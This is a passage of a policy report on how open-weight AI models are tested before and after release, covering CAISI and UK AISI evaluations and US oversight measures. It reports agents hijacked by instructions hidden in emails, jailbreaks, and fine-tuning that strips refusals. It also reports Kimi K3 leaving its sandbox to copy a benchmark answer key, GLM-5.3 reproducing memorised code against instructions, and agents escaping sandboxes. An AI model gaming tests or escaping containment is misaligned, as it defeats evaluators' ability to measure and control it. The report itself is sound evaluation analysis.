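None of the reviewers repeated the fine-tuning, so nobody independently checked whether OpenAI had made the model as capable as it could be. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for such fine-tuning. SecureBio did test the fine-tuned model, both by hand and with its own benchmarks, and found it generally better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model, but less reliable than o3.

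How far the developer pushed the simulated attack is the hardest part of the test to take on trust. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to stop the attack early, and an outsider reading the paper could not easily tell. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and it accepted several suggestions that could have produced a worse result for the release. Anyone with enough money can now repeat the test on the public weights, but the result can no longer affect the decision to release them.

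The reviewers could not fully check the conclusion either. METR asked for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers can see that the altered model scored below o3 on most tests, but they have to trust OpenAI that o3 was below the High threshold.

METR's review did not cover the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also left out the possibility that a biology company could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result. Someone else could then misuse the more capable model without paying for the retraining. OpenAI assumed an attacker who did all the work alone, but real users can build on each other's models for years.

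Petropoulos and colleagues criticise OpenAI for deciding without external oversight. The criticism is a little harsh on the testing, which the reviewers improved, but it is accurate about the decision, because OpenAI could have rejected every recommendation and released the model anyway.

### The problem with "no worse than existing models"

OpenAI's second question concerned marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other tools. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, keeping a new one private prevents little harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus on judging the risks of openness this way.

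OpenAI added models to its gpt-oss comparison while it was still testing. It started with R1-0528, which the altered gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's tests. After Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, OpenAI included both and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The new models did reduce what gpt-oss added, but the conclusion depended on when those models came out. If OpenAI had decided a few weeks earlier, the same weights might have looked like a bigger step.

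The comparison was also uneven. OpenAI trained its own model, gpt-oss, to be dangerous and let it browse the web. It mostly tested rival models without browsing and never fine-tuned them, using jailbreak prompts instead to get past their refusals. Fine-tuning and browsing would probably have raised the rivals' scores, so the true gap was likely smaller than the measured one, which supports OpenAI's conclusion.

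Two models with equal scores can carry different risks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison ignores how easy a model is to run and fine-tune. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end chip and the smaller one on an ordinary computer, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times the size of the larger one. A release can therefore give many more people access to an existing ability without improving on the best score.

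A more serious problem arises when developers repeat this reasoning. Suppose they treat a five-point gain on some test as significant, and five models are released, each four points better than the best open-weight model before it. All five pass, but the last is 20 points above the original baseline. If real danger begins 15 points above that baseline, the fourth release crosses the line even though it adds only four points.

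The weights of earlier models stay in circulation, so this baseline can rise but is very unlikely to fall. A developer that does no safety testing still raises it for everyone else. Petropoulos and colleagues call OpenAI's approach a "moving target" and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. The next careful developer's comparison will include those models.

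Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small steps doesn't carry open-weight models to a dangerous level unnoticed. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by checking both whether the model reached the High threshold and whether it outperformed its rivals. The two results are easy to combine while both are negative, but it is harder to decide what to do when a model crosses the threshold and a rival has already released one that is just as capable. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open-weight models would reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

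There is a reasonable argument for releasing in that case, since holding the model back would disappoint legitimate users and do little to stop an attacker who can use the rival's model. But the developer should at least show that the rival's model is as dangerous after the same fine-tuning, and as cheap to use. It could also compare its model with the best open-weight model from a fixed date, such as two years earlier, and report the total change since then. This wouldn't stop another company from releasing first, but it would show when a series of small increases in risk had added up to a large one.

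### What other developers publish

RAND, an American research institute, has published the broadest review of current practice. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluations mostly suit closed models and miss risks that come with publishing weights. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models (PE1 to PE4). Of the 37 open-weight model families they examined, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four and most met none.

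"Proportional" here means suited to the added risks of open weights. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav et al., 2026), which Paskov also worked on, instead uses the word to mean that an evaluation is worth the burden on the developer. That burden includes computing power, staff time and release delays, according to *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. One of the paper's conditions is that the evaluation must provide meaningful information about the risk. A refusal test alone provides little if the risk comes from people who will remove the refusals. A worst-case fine-tuning test is far more informative, but a seven-figure simulated attack would be excessive for a small model far from the frontier. Developers could start with cheap fine-tuning and pay for the expensive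 version only if the results come close to a danger level.

The earlier survey by Casper and colleagues found a worst-case fine-tuning test only for gpt-oss, which is consistent with RAND's findings. The two studies are not fully independent, because Casper also co-wrote RAND's, and both rely at least partly on what developers choose to disclose.

Among the Chinese developers' reports in that survey, Alibaba's on Qwen3 contained one to three sentences about choosing training data for safety. The reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the safeguards or tests that the survey looked for. Some companies have since improved their practices, including Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3 in stages. Moonshot's figure for how much removing cybersecurity data weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro is more useful than a refusal rate because it measures ability. It would be even more useful if Moonshot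 had also reported how much fine-tuning it takes to restore that ability.

The survey of ten developers did not include Meta or Mistral, so it cannot show whether those two do better. Wallace and colleagues criticise Meta's Llama 3 report, among others, for studying only the released version. That criticism concerns a 2024 model and does not establish how Meta tested Muse Spark.

Another difficulty is that a developer may not think its models need such tests. NVIDIA (2025) stated in its risk framework that it had no frontier models in development, though it could use its existing process to look for dangerous abilities in its other advanced models. Its report on the Nemotron-Nano model that year included a paragraph on safe training data and nothing on tampering. By July 2026 it had a much more prominent model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned its own safety study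 of that model and two others. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) contrasts open-weight models with closed ones such as Claude Opus 4.8, which come with detailed safety reports.

Some supporters of open weights would reply that the public can do much of this work after release. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that publishing weights lets many more people find a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards for it. Several of the findings in the previous section came about this way, but the public's work mostly helps with the next model, because nobody can recall the one already published.

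### Model Risk Bench and the Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia has since helped to build a shared set of tests called Model Risk Bench, which it launched on 1 December 2026 with Microsoft and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia introduced this industry coalition in July 2026, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that oversees many open-source projects, took over its stewardship in September. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the other contributors include Cisco, Hugging Face and Scale AI.

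Model Risk Bench is a set of tools that anyone can download from the code-sharing site GitHub. It starts with a common list of risks that Nvidia and Microsoft wrote for businesses. Developers can test a model for those risks, train it further to correct the weaknesses they find, and test it again to see whether the training worked. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built the same list into its Safety Index, which ranks open-weight and closed models together. The index includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a useless model that refuses everything would look safe.

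This should make the basic tests more consistent. Small developers can use them instead of inventing their own, and customers can compare models on the same scale. The approach suits a company that wants to run a model safely and will keep the model's safeguards in place. Such a company can find out which model is least likely to give its staff or customers harmful answers, and whether extra training would help.

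The published description of Model Risk Bench does not include worst-case fine-tuning. The benchmark uses further training to strengthen a model's safeguards and measures the improvement, while an attacker would use further training to remove them. A model could therefore score very well on the Safety Index and still stop refusing harmful requests after a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning. Two models with the same score might also differ greatly in how much information about biological weapons they contain, if both refuse to discuss the subject.

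Adding such a test would be harder than adding another list of questions. The alliance would have to agree on how much the simulated attacker can spend and which alterations to try, and someone would have to pay for the computing power. Casper and colleagues mention two existing toolkits that run a range of tampering attacks on a model, which the alliance could build on. In a modest version, the alliance could fine-tune every model with the same small budget and publish the scores before and after. That would fall well short of OpenAI's test, but it would show buyers and regulators how much a model's scores change after a small amount of fine-tuning.

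## What have outside testers found after release?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can test it without the developer's help. Government institutes and security companies have found that leading Chinese open-weight models trail the best American closed models by several months, and that the Chinese models' safeguards rarely stop hacking tasks. Testers have also corrected some developers' claims. But outsiders mostly have to infer why a model behaves as it does, and their results usually come after copies are already circulating.

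### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, as President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

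The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tested whether agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, could be hijacked by malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on frontier American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

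For an open-weight model, the hijacking result is more useful than the jailbreak result. Hijacking harms the person using the model, who has an incentive to keep its defences in place, so a poor result is a good reason to choose another model. The jailbreak result is a weaker guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, because someone with the weights who wants to misuse the model can remove its refusals.

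CAISI's later evaluations varied in what they covered. The table includes its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which describes the testing method most fully.

| Published | Open-weight model | Capability | Harmful requests and hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Far weaker than US models on both |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind GPT-5 on seven of eight benchmarks | No results |
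| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the US frontier | No results |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older | Mixed on harmful requests; resisted public hijacking attacks |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | Well behind leading US models in cybersecurity, the only field tested | Safeguards did not prevent hacking tasks; no hijacking results |

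In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Kimi did slightly better than GPT-5 on one mathematics test. CAISI also found that Kimi's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English, so a tester working only in English would have missed most of the effect.

CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro less capable than DeepSeek's own figures indicated. Those figures put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro nearly matched the leading models in mathematics, but it scored 44% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

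CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam research. Each model has an ability θ, like a student, and each task has a difficulty δ, like an exam question. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then compares each model's ability with the American trend over time. On its scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. The method assumes that each model has one general ability, so the "eight months" figure averages V4 Pro's small gap in mathematics with its much wider gap in software engineering.

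For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers that CAISI controlled. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check their set-up. They then hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using whichever of 31 public attacks worked best on each model. None of these hijacked GLM-5.2. When they used an automated system that kept searching for better attacks, GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than the other open-weight models but easier than the American closed ones. CAISI also ran security tests on DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and judged GLM-5.2 probably the hardest of the open-weight models to hijack.

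GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on whether a request looked malicious. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

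Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model in between and released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to build attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

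The institutes also used "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed points out that the later steps are harder, so the gap in ability is probably wider than the difference in steps. The simulated network had no defenders and no alarms that would have counted against the attacker.

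### Are the comparisons fair?

DeepSeek chose the benchmarks on which V4 Pro looked strong, but CAISI could also have chosen tests that favoured American models. CAISI says it committed to its list before seeing the results. The list included two tests with unpublished questions, which DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on. This is a good answer, but outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, just as they cannot inspect Moonshot's internal tests. They therefore have to trust CAISI about one of the results that most widened the gap.

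The safeguard tests are harder to interpret because, in the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American closed models with their developers' outer filters running and the open-weight models with no filters. CAISI says this matches what a user would get from each. The comparison is sensible for a company choosing a model to run itself, but it exaggerates how much better the American developers trained their models to refuse. A cloud company could also put filters around GLM-5.2.

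For the capability tests, CAISI turned off the American models' outer filters so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. It left every model's built-in refusals in place, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. Because it had GLM-5.2's weights, CAISI could have fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. These evaluations therefore made little use of the extra access that published weights give.

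The Kimi K3 results are the least complete. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited the institutes to a few tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. CAISI's own report that month gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, not 24%, so differences of a few points on that benchmark mean little. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome on any of the 41 flaws, which is stronger evidence than a small difference in scores.

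Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented its 2025 results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Readers might reasonably wonder whether CAISI could publish results that undercut this political message, but its later work suggests that it can. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

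### The British study of the gap in cybersecurity

Britain's AISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with its own tests. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also covers DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest tasks needed some technical background, and the hardest needed more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

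On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. UK AISI combined the two results for GLM-5.2 to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate fits DeepSeek V4-Pro less well, because that model did worse on the network attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the leading cyber models even then.

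UK AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The results also cannot show whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The testers did not tune their set-up for the open-weight models, so they probably underestimated those models' abilities slightly.

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from this study. CAISI's figures show that the gap can vary by capability, with GLM-5.2 four months behind in cybersecurity but six months behind overall. Neither figure measures the gap in biology, which could be larger or smaller.

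Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts could help a lot if success were partly luck, but not if the model always failed at the same step.

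Test results for newer models are less consistent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security company Irregular found that the model could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Anthropic, which sells competing models, reported a much smaller gap. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of its attempts, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos model did so in 14%.

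In November, another security company, A Security, published a test in which open-weight models did best. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in a set of web applications, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each model worked inside A Security's own system and followed leads it had been given, which is probably easier than planning a long attack alone. Open-weight models may therefore have caught up with closed models at finding flaws while still trailing them by months at complete attacks.

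### What happened with Kimi K3

In August 2026, Frontier Security, an American start-up, disclosed that Kimi K3 had left its test environment. Frontier was testing the model's defensive security skills in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The sandbox software came from UK AISI. RANE (2026) dates the announcement to 5 August and attributes the escape to a network misconfiguration in that software. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the model went online instead of solving its task, copied the benchmark's answer key from GitHub and read the solution.

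Kimi K3 did not break into any outside website or service, as Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* noted. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done so in other incidents that summer. "Escape" is a strong word for what happened, since Kimi K3 used a connection that should have been closed. The incident is better evidence that the model will cheat on a test than that it can break out of a secure environment.

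Little public information is available. The press accounts rely on a post by Frontier, which Wired was the first to report, and they differ on details. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, places the tests in the UK, probably because the software comes from there. Other testers may use the same software, so it matters whether the fault lay in the software or in how Frontier had set it up. Since Kimi K3's weights are public, another team could repeat the task in the same faulty sandbox and measure how often the model cheats.

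### What only the developer can supply

Kimi K3 found its answers online, but a model can also remember answers from training. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), remembered code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular told it not to. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this. Irregular could have picked code the model had never seen if it had Z.ai's training records. Testers who lack those records have to write new material, as A Security did for its web applications.

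Training records might also help testers look for behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Even testers who have the weights may miss such behaviour, because they may never try the input that triggers it. Records of the training data could narrow the search, but a developer that had deliberately planted the behaviour would be unlikely to hand them over.

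Earlier checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, would show when an ability or a habit of cheating first appeared. Without them, outsiders can still compare a developer's hosted service with its published weights, but even that is difficult without help. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's service, which had reasoning and a filter switched on, to a copy of the weights on another host, which had both switched off. Because the host and the reasoning setting also changed, the comparison cannot show how much of any difference came from the filter.

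Developers also know what has gone wrong inside their own companies. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched Chinese developers' technical papers for security incidents. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their sandboxes already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing a security incident in another organisation's systems. Such incidents may not have happened, but the papers can't establish that, because many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal tests. The public knows that OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and into Hugging Face partly because OpenAI disclosed it, and nobody could have learned of it by examining a model's weights.

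Developers can also give outside testers time. American companies that have agreements with CAISI let it test models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Z.ai offered something similar with GLM-5.3's staged release, but *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported a delay of only two weeks, which is short for a thorough outside test. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after that model's release.

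### What a late result can still change

Government testers have become much faster. CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation eight months after R1 came out, but its GLM-5.2 report took only a month. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared four days before Moonshot's planned date for publishing the weights, so in principle it could have affected the decision. Moonshot went ahead with the release, which the institutes had no power to delay. It had little reason to stop, since the assessment found the model well behind the American frontier.

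Once the weights are public, test results are most useful to people who have not yet decided how to use the model. If tests show that a model is easily hijacked, a company can avoid giving it access to its email. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably a model follows restrictions before they give it more autonomy. Hosts can use the results to decide whether to offer the model and which filters to apply.

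UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Testing an open-weight model after release is too late to provide that time for the abilities it already has, but the measured gap helps defenders estimate when the next ones will arrive. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. A gap of 4 to 7 months would put a comparable open-weight model between August and November, though UK AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its study whether open-weight developers would match that jump so quickly.

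Test results can also influence the developer's next release. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 a month after CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 would help build cyberattacks, although nothing shows that the report caused the delay. None of this stops someone who already has a copy of a model from misusing it. A detailed public account of a dangerous ability could help that person, so testers who find one after release may have to warn hosts and likely victims privately before publishing.

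## What does the United States ask of open-weight developers?

No federal rule requires an American developer to test an open-weight model before publishing it. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, and officials left open-weight models out of its main review process when they presented it in August 2026. Six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have since promised internal controls and outside audits, with no exception for open weights. California, New York and Illinois have binding laws, but those in California and New York apply only to developers that use a very large amount of computing power. Many open-weight models probably fall below that threshold.

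### CAISI's testing agreements

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they had held since 2024 to fit the priorities in President Trump's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some of them on unreleased models.

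Tom's Hardware described the five companies as every major American frontier developer, though they did not include Meta or Nvidia, which both publish weights. Some of the five also publish weights, including OpenAI (gpt-oss) and Google (Gemma). These companies could offer CAISI their open-weight models before release, as they do with closed ones. Because CAISI can test open weights after release without anyone's agreement, as it did with GLM-5.2, an agreement is most useful in the weeks before publication.

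CAISI cannot require any of this. It has no permanent basis in law, and none of the bills that would give it one had passed when the companies signed.

### The order of 2 June

Around the time of the May agreements, news reports suggested that the administration might make pre-release reviews mandatory, but the order Trump signed on 2 June was milder. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026) traces the order to new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. According to the analysis, the administration had earlier considered a 90-day review period, which the final order cut to 30 days. Trump had also called off a first signing because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

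The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can then work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

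The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public might wait longer than 30 days. This sequence would suit an open-weight developer quite well, and it resembles Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3.

The order does not mention open or closed models. It rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence or approval for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, which is broad enough to include publishing weights. Whether a model is covered depends only on its cybersecurity capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not be covered, although OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss left a smaller margin in biology than in cybersecurity.

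The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Someone who downloads a model, removes its refusals and uses it in an attack could therefore be prosecuted under existing criminal law. But the order places no duty on someone who only publishes the altered model.

The analysis on Mondaq suggests that voluntary reviews may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that declines risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The government's delay of GPT-5.6 makes this plausible. A small developer with no government customers would probably feel less pressure.

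### The unpublished framework

Officials had finished the framework by early August and went through it with company staff at the White House on 4 August. They did not publish it, so most of what the public knows about its contents comes from unnamed people familiar with the meetings.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, several of these people said the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework reportedly stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three unnamed people described the same exemption to POLITICO. The two outlets may have spoken to some of the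 same people.

Axios also reported that a closed model would stay in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials asked companies to submit versions close to the one they planned to release. An open-weight developer could meet all these requirements before publication, so the requirements do not explain why the framework excluded open models.

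The reported definition also leaves a gap. A company might submit a closed model for review and decide six months later to publish its weights. The government would have tested the model as a product whose developer could monitor users and add filters. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the company should then submit the model again.

### Did the administration add open models?

Officials told companies at the August meeting that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, according to unnamed people familiar with the meeting cited by Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a Wired report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

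Such a step would be compatible with the reported promise not to restrict open models after release, because the review happens before release. The administration would mainly need to change the definition of a covered model.

By early December, there was no public confirmation that it had done so. In the last public account of its wording, the framework still excludes open models. The administration could have changed the wording privately, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. OpenAI chose to reveal that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra, but an open-weight developer could have had a similar review without telling anyone.

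This secrecy is a particular problem for smaller open-weight developers. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. One exception was Nvidia, whose staff took part in the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. A start-up that was not invited cannot tell whether the government would want to see its next model, or how to prepare for a review if the exemption ended.

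Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. That seems right, because a developer could train its model on test questions it knew, but not on a definition or a timetable.

The framework was unlikely to reach Chinese developers because it depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government, and Moonshot has little reason to give American officials an unreleased model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Officials have considered trade and procurement measures for those models instead.

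### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
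2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and oversees the repairs.

None of these commitments distinguishes between open-weight and closed models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes passages that refer to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". On a natural reading, Meta and Nvidia promised the same controls for a frontier model whether or not they publish its weights. Nvidia may have more room to dispute which of its models count as frontier models, since its 2025 risk framework stated that it had none in development.

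The commitments are harder to keep once the weights are public, because Meta cannot monitor or correct the copies that other people run, or ensure that an altered copy will not hack into anything.

Before publication, an auditor could still check whether the developer had tested what the model would do after someone removed its refusals, and a board committee could refuse to publish until it had seen the results. The Accord requires neither step. It also lets each company choose its own auditor and sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out.

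The Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices, might still pursue a company that ignored its public commitments. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But the Accord is worded so generally that it would be hard to prove a company had broken it.

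Some important developers did not sign the Accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing. Two months later, Amazon published the weights of Ergo. Microsoft has still not signed, though it has agreed to CAISI testing. Meta has signed the Accord but was not among the companies in CAISI's May announcement.

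Congress might eventually turn some of these promises into law, a possibility the Accord allows for. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) noted that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with requirements for risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation. A federal task force announced on 4 October is also due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027.

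### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December officials met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the Accord. CNA (2026) reported the dates the White House announced:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

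Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the December announcement should include a timetable for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

These dates make the Accord more concrete, but each company should hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start without knowing exactly what to check. The board meeting is only an aim. The announced dates include no deadline for finishing an audit or publishing its results, and they would not stop a signatory from publishing a model's weights before its auditor had finished examining the controls.

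### California's SB 53

State law goes further by creating duties that a company cannot decline. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. At typical efficiency, that many operations would take an Nvidia H100 chip roughly 70 million hours. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours to train gpt-oss-120b, so that model is well below the threshold, but OpenAI is still covered if it has trained another model above it.

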